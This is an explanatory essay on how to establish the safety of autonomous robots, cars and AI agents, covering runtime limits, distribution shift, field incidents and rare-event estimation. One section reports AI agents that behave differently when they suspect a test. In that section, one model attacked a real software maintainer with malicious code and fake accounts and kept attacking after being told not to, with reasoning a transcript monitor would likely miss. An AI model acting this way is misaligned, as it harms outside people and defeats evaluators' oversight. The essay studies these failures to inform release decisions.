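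Other designers keep learning out of the safety layer. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, whose driver still has to supervise, runs a learned driving system alongside a "classical safety stack", according to Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. Bansal and colleagues build on an earlier system, Perception Simplex, that detects obstacles by grouping laser measurements with a conventional algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Engineers can then calculate a speed at which the car can always stop for such an obstacle.

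Suppose k is 0.1 and b is 10 centimetres for the hospital robot. It would be guaranteed to detect a 30-centimetre obstacle from 2 metres away, but a 20-centimetre one only from 1 metre, which would lower its speed limit on a dry floor from 1.56 to 1 m/s. A drip line lying on the floor is lower than 10 centimetres, so its detection would not be guaranteed at any distance. The detector also registers only that an obstacle is present, not what it is, so the robot would brake for a drifting balloon as it would for a patient.

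Bansal and colleagues try to reduce such needless stops by letting the safety layer use some learned information, which certification standards normally prohibit. They derive conditions under which this preserves the original guarantee. Their example, detecting the position of lane markings, is a favourable case because the lane and obstacle detectors do not use each other's outputs. This answers part of the objection, but the guarantee still covers only obstacles that the conventional detector is certain to find.

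### Hazards that nobody wrote down

During the F-16 tests, the aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not prevent this because it had no limit on speed loss. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and on the angle at which its wings meet the air.

Designers of road vehicles also tend to concentrate on physical hazards near the car. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most existing safety filters check for collisions, road edges and whether the next manoeuvre is possible. These filters would miss a command that leaves the vehicle unable to finish its journey. Similarly, a hospital robot could obey every speed limit and still deliver medicine to the wrong ward.

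Damage can also invalidate a proof that was correct when engineers wrote it. The robot's speed limit assumes a certain deceleration, and worn brakes would make that assumption wrong. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system moves, so the original backup may no longer work. They therefore extend the design to handle physical failures as well as software faults.

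In a few narrow problems, engineers can list every error. Aviation researchers want to compress the large tables behind ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, into a neural network that fits on existing hardware. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a method that compares the network with the original table and stores a correction for every input the network gets wrong. This makes even a poor network safe, although it needs more corrections. The method works because the table already contains the right answer for every input, and no such table exists for a setting like a hospital corridor.

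Defenders of verified limits can reply that a good limit also reduces harm from hazards that nobody listed. A slow, light robot does less damage in almost any collision, whatever caused it. This argument is strong for collisions, but a low top speed doesn't stop the robot from pulling out a patient's drip.

### When stopping is dangerous

Perception Simplex can only bring a car to a complete stop, which may block a fire engine or cause a rear-end crash. The robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it was also carrying out a planned stop. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so Guardrails uses a turn instead.

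Bansal and colleagues let the learned controller revise its plan before the backup intervenes. If the first plan breaks a safety rule, the safety layer sends that rule back to the learned controller, which proposes a new plan. The car follows the new plan if it passes the check and otherwise falls back on the verified action. A hospital robot could use this method to steer around a patient instead of stopping in the corridor.

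The chosen action has been proven to always obey the rules, provided the check is correct and the car always has a verified action that leaves it in another safe state. The second condition may fail when a robot has stopped in front of a resuscitation team, because standing still delays the team and moving could hit someone. The designers could add a rule against stopping in doorways, but they would then have to prove that the robot can always reach a better place, even with a failed sensor or a crowd around it.

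A simpler remedy is a brake that staff can release by hand to push a stopped robot out of the way. The hospital would then have to make sure that nobody released the brake on a ramp.

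## Whether use will resemble the test

A braking test on one hospital's vinyl floor can give the wrong stopping distance for another hospital's polished stone. Every criterion based on counts has the same problem. The formulas that turn past clean trips, training examples or calibration cases into a limit on future failures assume that future trips will come from the same mix of situations. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix in testing and the mix in use. A new building, a new season or a software update can cause it, and with some AI agents, so can the end of testing itself.

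### How far a guarantee travels

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound for a rule h that a system learns in one setting, the source, and then uses in another, the target:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The divergence d measures how much the two settings differ in terms of the rules the system can learn. The two rules in any pair disagree at some rate in each setting, and half of d is the largest difference between the two rates across all pairs. For example, one controller might treat shiny patches of floor as water while another ignores them. If they disagree on 1% of trips in the old hospital and 11% in a new one with polished floors, half of d is at least 10 percentage points.

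The maker can estimate d without knowing what the right decisions would have been. It can push the robot through the new hospital, record what the sensors pick up, and compare the recordings with old ones. More general measures of the distance between two settings cannot be estimated accurately from any finite sample without further assumptions.

The last term, λ, is the smallest total error that any single rule could have across the two settings. Suppose a blue light above a door means "wait" in the first hospital and "enter" in the second, and the robot meets such a light on 2% of trips in each. The recordings look the same, so d may be zero. But a rule that is right about the light in one hospital is wrong in the other, so λ is at least 2%. More recordings would not reveal the problem. Someone who knows the new hospital has to label cases there by stating what the robot should have done,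 and the maker had hoped to avoid needing those labels.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a related bound with one term that grows when the mix of inputs changes, as with the polished floors, and another that grows when the right answers change, as with the blue light.

Neither bound is much use at the hospital's level of safety. Even if half of d were only 1%, it would add a thousand times the injury target to the limit. The robot might still be safe in the new building, since the bound describes a worst case and ignores the possibility that the new setting is easier than the old one. The maker could reweight its old results to match the new mix, for example by counting each wet-floor trip ten times. But reweighting can't help with situations that never occurred in the old hospital, and theorists have found cases in which it makes the errors much worse.

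### A second city or a new version

Assessors who cannot measure the difference between two settings may still have a view about which is safer. Conservative Bayesian inference takes the least favourable prior that fits the assessors' stated beliefs. Zhao and colleagues extended it to a car that has driven in city A and is about to start in city B, where the assessors also state how confident they are that B is no more dangerous for the car than A.

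Suppose the car has driven the 69 million clean miles in A that assessors with 90% prior confidence in its engineering goal require. To be 95% confident that it is also at least as safe as human drivers in B, they need more miles:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

A doubt of one percentage point therefore adds 19 million miles to the test miles needed. The worst-case prior assigns that doubt to the possibility that the car is almost perfectly safe in A but slightly too dangerous in B. Such a car would be expected to drive clean miles in A, so observing them does nothing to rule this possibility out.

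More miles in A can even increase the number required in B. In the 80% case, the formula requires at least about 160 million miles in B, however far the car has driven in A. After 10 billion clean miles in A, the requirement would be about 260 million. A record that long is more likely to come from a nearly perfect car than from one that merely meets the engineering goal, which makes the awkward possibility more likely. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a "too good to be true" case.

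B needs 170 million miles when A needed only 69 million because the assessors had direct reasons to believe that the car met its goal in A, and for B they have only a comparison with A. An assessor who finds this odd might prefer to discard the evidence from A and start again, but that would not supply the missing reasons for B. If the assessors do have equally good reasons to trust the car in B, they should state them, and the requirement falls.

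The same calculation works for software, with the old version as A and the new one as B. Suppose the old version of the hospital robot has made the 75,000 clean trips that assessors with 90% prior confidence require. After an update, if the assessors are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 21,000 more clean trips, which would take ten robots three weeks. If they are 80% sure, it needs about 190,000, which would take ten robots just over six months. A maker that updates its software every month could keep up in the first case but would fall further behind with each update in the second.

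Small doubts also add up. If the maker installs ten updates without testing in between and is 99% confident that each did no harm, its confidence that the final version is no worse than the original may be as low as 90%. The requirement is then about 127,000 trips.

The 99% estimate might be reasonable for a change to the charging schedule, which doesn't affect the driving software. It is much harder to defend for a retrained neural network, because retraining can alter the robot's behaviour in situations where nobody meant to change it. California avoids relying on such an estimate by requiring a modified permit for certain changes to a service, but a company can retrain a network without making any of those changes.

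### The Cruise crash

A Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, then pulled over with her underneath it. According to Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software wrongly classified the impact as a collision from the side. The car was programmed to respond by leaving the traffic lane, and it dragged her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour.

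California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The following year it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports to NHTSA. Any criterion based on a log of failures also depends on the company's willingness to record them.

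A mileage test would probably have missed the fault. Cruise later estimated, from very little data, that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a test would need 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of including such a crash. Cruise's driverless cars had driven about 5 million miles, which gave a 5% to 39% chance. Over the 50,000 miles that California requires for a testing phase, the chance was at most 0.5%.

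Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as human Uber drivers. A stricter limit on ordinary crashes might therefore have kept the cars off the road and prevented the injury, even if no one had found the fault.

A scenario catalogue would have exposed this failure only if someone had thought to include a case where a stationary car starts to pull over with a person underneath. An uncertainty estimate would have helped only if the software had assigned low confidence to its interpretation of the collision. The dragging lasted a few seconds, too short for a remote worker to understand the scene and stop the car.

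The best candidate is a fixed limit, such as a rule that the car stays where it is after any collision until a person has checked. This rule would have prevented the dragging even though the car misclassified the collision, because the car had still detected an impact. Cruise's fix was a narrower version that kept the car stationary after more kinds of crash. Under the broad rule, a car stopped on a fast road may cause a second collision, and Cruise had programmed the pull-over to avoid that danger.

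### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened already, given how many miles Waymo's cars drove.

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses between the start of the school year in August and late November. At least five came in November, after Waymo had said it had updated the software to solve the problem. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. The district reported more violations after that, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, began its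 own inquiry. In one January case, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

No child was hurt in these incidents, so counting injuries would not have revealed the problem. Waymo had driven more than 100 million driverless miles by then, which gave strong evidence about common collisions but much weaker evidence about encounters with school buses, since these run for only a few hours on school days and rarely in July.

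A coverage criterion with a separate pass rate for school buses could have caught the problem, provided the tests included enough buses with different lights and stop signs. Just listing a category would not have been enough, since Waymo's twelve release criteria already include obeying traffic law. The uncertainty criterion partly worked in the January case, because the car sent the right question. But the theorems about asking for help assume that the mentor answers correctly.

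The repairs also show why a new version needs its own evidence. At Austin's rate of more than one violation a week, even a useless update would often have been followed by a week without violations. Under the zero-failure formula, it takes a little over two weeks of school without a violation to be 95% confident that an update has reduced the rate at all, and far longer to show that the problem is gone.

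### Systems that can recognise a test

Some AI agents write in their reasoning that they think they are being tested. If an agent behaves well because of that belief, releasing it changes its behaviour even when the tasks, software and users stay the same.

Suppose training could produce either an agent that always behaves well or one that behaves well in tests and badly everywhere else. The two never disagree in testing and always disagree in use, so half of d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is 1, its largest possible value. The bound then allows any error rate in use, however long the clean record in testing.

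In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

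The model had described its targets as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation without an internet connection and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. The model increasingly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone real, but it attacked just as often as before when they let it continue the task. After they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

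Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the cause is "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They had no access to the details of the model's training, so their evidence is indirect. Whatever the cause, the gap between answers and actions matters for release decisions, because a developer could interview such a model at length about what it is allowed to do and learn little about how it behaves in the middle of a long task.

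They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. The newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

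Suppose an agent completes 3,000 sandboxed tasks without a harmful action. If it recognised 90% of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in use, only the other 300 are evidence of how it will behave in use. The 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in use then rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. If it recognised every task as a test, the results put no limit on that rate.

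Nobody knows how often models recognise that they are being tested. Counting written suspicions may give too low a figure, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 2% of cases. When AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of its conduct in 45%, though the question itself may have caused some of those suspicions.

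METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, met a similar problem when it assessed a whole safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what their developers intended. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and less because of the safeguards and training. They did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

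METR's review was fairly light. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though METR states that nothing was redacted and that its conclusions did not change. If METR is right about why the risk is low, the argument will not carry over to the next model. A more capable successor is like a city B that the assessors already have reason to think is worse than city A.

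The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on companies' alignment benchmarks. Hauer and colleagues' recorded traffic scenarios lost value when the driving software changed, but the software was not learning to recognise the recordings.

### Restoring some of the record's weight

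A clean sandbox record can still be useful if the sandbox is realistic enough. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They built the setting to resemble real internal use and checked that the models could not reliably distinguish its transcripts from those of real work. They found no confirmed sabotage in four models.

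That check addresses the main objection because it measures how recognisable the test is to the model. AISI called the results for three of the models encouraging. It also warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. Evaluators would learn little about such a model from a realistic scenario in which sabotage would obviously fail.

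Failures in a sandbox are better evidence of how a model will behave in real use than successes are. But a model that misbehaves while stating that its surroundings are fake might behave better in real ones. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, attempted to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's scenarios, but in 89% of runs it had stated that the results it received were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence. Mythos 5 had also stated that its targets were simulated when they were real people.

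Monitoring a system after release doesn't depend on use resembling the test, because the evidence comes from use itself. Monitoring helped in July, when AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and traced them to the agents under test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The team discovered this only after the agents had acted, so this kind of monitoring suits mistakes that people can still undo.

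The kind of evidence a monitor checks also matters. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which Mythos 5's faulty reasoning made its actions appear justified, so Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged them. A check on network traffic doesn't depend on the model's explanation. In the hospital, the equivalent would be a sensor that records how close the robot came to a patient, however the robot's software classified the patient.

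Making tests more like real use would make their results more informative, but it would not by itself make an agent safe. OpenAI found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the internal traffic it examined, all of which was real work. At that rate, 100,000 tasks a day would include 760 in which an agent might act as if the files and people involved were not real.

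## Whether rare disasters can be ruled out unseen

Even if the hospital could guarantee that trips after release would come from exactly the same mix as the supervised ones, the robot could still cause a disaster in a situation that the test was too short to include.

### Two robots with the same record

Two hypothetical delivery robots behave identically except when a fallen patient is lying in the robot's path, which happens on one trip in 100,000. The safe robot stops, and the dangerous one drives over the patient. The planned fleet would meet this situation about once a day.

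In 3,000 supervised trips, the chance of meeting a fallen patient is just under 3%. If nobody falls, the two robots produce the same records with the same probabilities. Now take any rule that releases the safe robot 95% of the time. Tests that include a fallen patient can account for at most 3 of those 95 percentage points. In the remaining 92, the dangerous robot would have produced the same record, so the rule releases it too:

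P(release dangerous robot) ≥ P(release safe robot) − P(situation appears) ≥ 95% − 3% = 92%.

The argument holds however the rule uses the record, whether the hospital counts trips, training examples or kinds of situation, averages the robot's uncertainty estimates, or gives the whole record to a committee. A rule strict enough to block the dangerous robot 95% of the time would release the safe one at most 8% of the time.

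A longer test helps against this robot. The hospital needs at least 230,000 trips to release the safe robot 95% of the time and block the dangerous one 95% of the time. But a test of that length has only a 2.3% chance of including a situation that occurs once in 10 million trips. A robot that is deadly only in that situation would again pass at least 92% of the time, and the fleet would meet the situation every 100 days.

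Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, uses Le Cam's two-point method to prove a general form of this result. It also covers situations that are rare in testing but common in use, such as snow for a car tested mostly in a mild climate. Suppose a situation comes up in one test in 100,000 but on one trip in ten after release, and the system either always causes harm in that situation or never does. Averaged over these two possibilities, any estimate of the harm rate from 3,000 tests will be off by at least 2.4 percentage points.

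Testers also cannot rule out rare disasters by staging situations, unless something outside the record gives them a clue about where to look. Srivastava places the dangerous inputs at random and lets the tester use earlier results to choose each test. If one possible set-up in 100,000 is dangerous and the hospital has no clue which, staging 3,000 of them has at most a 3% chance of finding it.

Inspecting the software may provide such a clue, because the two robots' programs differ even when their records match. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that looking inside a model is more promising than testing it from outside. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. His team's experiments used language models with one to four layers, which are tiny by current standards. Inspecting the software also can't reveal a hazard in the building.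 Two identical robots could have different effects if one hospital had a faulty fire door that closed on patients whenever a robot stopped beside it.

### When harm has no upper limit

After 300,000 trips without harm, the hospital can be 95% confident that the robot does harm on at most one trip in 100,000. If the worst it can do is break someone's hip, the fleet would break at most one hip a day on average. If it could start a fire that killed 200 people, the same record would be compatible with an average of 200 deaths a day.

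If there is no limit to how bad a disaster can be, no record, however long, can establish an upper limit on the average harm. For any test, there could be a disaster rare enough that it probably would not have occurred during the test, yet severe enough to outweigh all the harm the test could have measured.

A large fleet also makes the worst case worse, because its robotaxis run the same software and share its faults. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman on a power cut that puts out all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, the other 20 are in trouble at the same moment. Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but not because of a shared software fault.

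The two-robot argument rules out only guarantees that depend on no assumptions. The zero-failure bound still holds if its assumptions about the trips are true, and it covers all disasters combined, including ones nobody has imagined. To claim a lower disaster rate than the bound allows, the hospital needs further assumptions about the robot or its surroundings.

### Extrapolating from near misses

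Hydrologists often have to use a century of records to estimate the height of a flood that comes once in a thousand years. They use *extreme-value theory*, which describes how the highest values in a large sample behave. The method requires a measure of how close each case came to disaster. For cars, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision with another road user.

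Suppose the hospital robot came within 40 centimetres of a person on 300 of its 3,000 trips, within 30 centimetres on 30 trips, and within 20 centimetres on 3. Passes become ten times rarer with each 10 centimetres closer. If the pattern continues, the robot will touch someone once in 100,000 trips. The estimate depends heavily on the few closest passes. If 6 trips instead of 3 had come within 20 centimetres, extending the trend from the last two figures would give one contact in 12,500 trips, eight times as often.

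The calculation also assumes that contact results from the same process as the near misses. The dangerous robot might keep a generous distance from everyone it detects, but fail to detect a fallen patient and drive over them. Its earlier distances would look excellent, with no series of gradually closer passes before the collision.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme-value theory to language models. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a million attempts, and developers can measure that probability even if the model never complies during an ordinary test. The method has four steps:

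1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n. The score at that point, −(ln n + b)/a, is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

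For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts succeeds once in 100 million (10^8) attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest of 10,000 prompts should succeed once in 100 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 once in 10.

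Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four Claude models from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would produce a harmful response. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

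The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders. But the probabilities were small, so the average error was under two percentage points. A separate experiment tested forecasts of the highest probability, across a large number of system prompts, that a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points.

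These forecasts covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. In its first year, the hospital fleet would make about 12,000 times as many trips as the robot's 3,000. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and they warn that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a case in which the method consistently underestimated the risk. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they used toxic prompts from real conversations and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

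They identify two possible causes. The scores may not follow a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that deployment contains. To study the second cause, they told a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32% of the prompts specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained none, the line described only the common prompts. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecaster that uses only the common prompts can do better.

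Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which reduced the forecasts' squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords kept out of training. When they left out a safeguard against making the model riskier and kept the same division into test and deployment prompts, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, both the forecast error and the risk fell. The training set included the rare kind of attack, so someone had to know about that kind already.

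### Making rare events common in simulation

With a simulator, testers can make a dangerous situation happen as often as they like and then correct for having done so. This is *importance sampling*. If p(x) is the probability of a situation x in real use and q(x) its probability in the simulator, the estimated rate of harm over k simulated trips is

rate = (1/k) × Σ harm(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where harm(xᵢ) is 1 if trip i causes harm and 0 otherwise.

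Suppose a patient steps out from behind a curtain in front of the robot on one trip in 10,000, and the robot hits the patient one time in ten. The true rate is then one collision in 100,000 trips. If testers make a patient step out on half of 1,000 simulated trips, they should see about 50 collisions. Each counts as 1/5,000 of a collision, because patients step out 5,000 times as often in the simulation as on ordinary trips. The estimate is therefore 50/5,000/1,000, which is again one in 100,000. The robot would need about 5 million ordinary trips to have 50 such collisions.

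The correction works only if q(x) is above zero for every situation in which harm can occur in practice. If the simulator never includes fallen patients, the estimate leaves out collisions with them, however many trips are simulated. The correction also requires accurate real-world frequencies. If patients step out on one trip in 1,000 but the calculation assumes one in 10,000, the true collision rate is ten times the estimate.

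Even a simulator that includes every hazard can make a system look safer than it is if testers concentrate on the wrong ones. Suppose fallen patients cause one more collision per 100,000 real trips but appear in only one simulated trip in a million. A run of 1,000 simulated trips would almost certainly include none, so the estimated collision rate would be half the true rate, and nothing in the results would reveal the error. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that existing methods can dangerously underestimate rare events in this way, and proposes an upper bound that allows for errors in what the method has learned about where failures occur.

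In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues used a neural network to decide when the cars around a simulated self-driving car should do something dangerous. The network is hard to train because almost nothing in ordinary traffic affects whether there will be a crash, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data. In one experiment, this left less than 1% of the time steps.

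On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, ordinary simulated traffic produced about one crash in 6.3 million tests. The altered traffic produced one in about 310, and the correction brought the estimate back to the ordinary rate. To estimate that rate to within 30%, Feng and colleagues needed an average of 91,000 tests in altered traffic, compared with 190 million in ordinary traffic. They also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware software among virtual cars on two test tracks. The 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other gave the same precision as more than 20 million in ordinary simulated traffic.

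The estimates matched a simulation of normal traffic, so they describe real roads only if that simulation does. If it keeps cars at a roundabout further apart than real drivers do, it will underestimate crashes and make the car look too safe, as *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* explains. Feng and colleagues varied mainly the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left out most other parts of the six-layer description of traffic, such as the weather.

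How often a hazard occurs can be easier to measure than how a robot responds to it. A hospital, for example, has probably recorded patients' falls for years. If those records showed that a robot would meet a fallen patient on one trip in 100,000, engineers could lay a dummy on the floor 300 times in varied positions. If the robot stopped every time, they could be 95% confident that it would fail on at most 1% of such encounters. The upper limit on collisions with fallen patients would then be one in 10 million trips, which 3,000 ordinary trips could not establish. But the dummies would have to resemble real patients to the robot's sensors, and the limit would cover only this hazard.

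Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a language model produces rare harmful responses. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal signals, collect harmful responses from it, and weight each by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the unsafe version. They can calculate these weights exactly because they have access to both models' probabilities. They also mix some of the original model into the unsafe one so that any response the original could produce can still be sampled.

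The method needed 500 samples for probabilities of around one in 10,000, and overall it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated sampling. Such low probabilities matter when people can repeat a request. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests in a single attempt, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Dorman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, reports that methods from statistical physics improved on direct sampling by a factor of 100 million.

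In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour in steps, using only the model's responses. If one prompt in ten produces a long response, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and so on, five steps reach a behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long output.

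These methods still require knowing what users will ask. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts from a mathematical distribution, and say their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When they instead measured the risk of many requests and extrapolated with extreme-value theory, they accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on new requests.

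### Restricting what can happen

A verified limit avoids the two-robot argument by making some disasters impossible. If a switch in the bumper cuts the motor on contact, the dangerous robot stops when it touches the fallen patient, even if it has not recognised a person.

A cap on severity also restores a limit on average harm. If the hospital could prove that no trip can do worse than bruise one person, 300,000 clean trips would mean, at 95% confidence, at most one bruise per 100,000 trips on average. This holds even for situations nobody has listed, provided the cap covers them.

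The proof can fail if the patient's hand is lower than the bumper, or if the robot does harm without touching anyone, for example by blocking a resuscitation team. Liu and Feng (2024) point out in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that formal proofs about driving depend on assumptions that are hard to check for every rare event. A limit on one robot also doesn't limit the fleet, because a power cut that stopped 20 robots in front of fire doors could be much worse than 20 separate stops on different days.

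### Too many rare situations to fix

Developers often hope to avoid such assumptions by fixing each dangerous situation as they discover it. Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary cars to show how this can fail. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, so each has about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
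| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds met in the test | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles per surprise after every fix | Potentially no more surprises | 1.01 million |

The car that faces many kinds of surprise becomes only 1% safer after a billion miles of testing and about 1,000 successful repairs. Koopman calls this a *heavy tail*, meaning that each rare situation adds almost nothing to the risk but together they make up most of it.

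The failure rate before the repairs is the same for both cars, so a company can't use it to tell which kind it has, but it can check whether the surprises repeat. If the same few recur, fixing them will help. If nearly every surprise is new, the missing mass is large and most of the risk lies in situations that the test never reached.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that real roads are closer to the second case because ordinary things can combine in endless ways. For example, a car can go once a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign has crossed, but if a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain enough of each combination. Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes a known problem, and cites Waymo's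 continued trouble with school buses. He thinks catching enough rare situations is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all, and that robotaxis will need remote human assistants until then.

Liu and Feng think the main problem is what they call the *curse of rarity*, rather than the shape of the tail. They say safety-critical events are so rare, among so many variables, that ordinary data contain very little information about them. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its settings in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. If only one example in 100,000 is useful, the rest can add noise without changing the average direction. Under some simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimated direction is then at least 100,000 times higher than if the training had used only the useful examples. As a system gets safer, its failures become rarer,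 so each further improvement is harder to learn.

This problem would remain even if there were only one kind of disaster. Dense reinforcement learning reduces the problem by discarding uneventful data, but it needs a simulator that can produce the rare events and a way to recognise them. The heavy tail is a separate difficulty, because a simulator can only produce more of the events that its designers included or that were in the data they used.

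### Whether skill carries over

The best reply to Koopman's argument is that 100,000 kinds of surprise could have far fewer causes. Suppose the car in the right-hand column has only 100 weaknesses, each responsible for 1,000 kinds of surprise. One weakness might be that it misjudges slippery surfaces, and another that it ignores objects it can't name. Each weakness would cause a surprise about once in 100 million miles, so it would show up about ten times during the test. If engineers fixed the weaknesses instead of how the car handles each individual situation, the car would improve as much as the one in the left-hand column.

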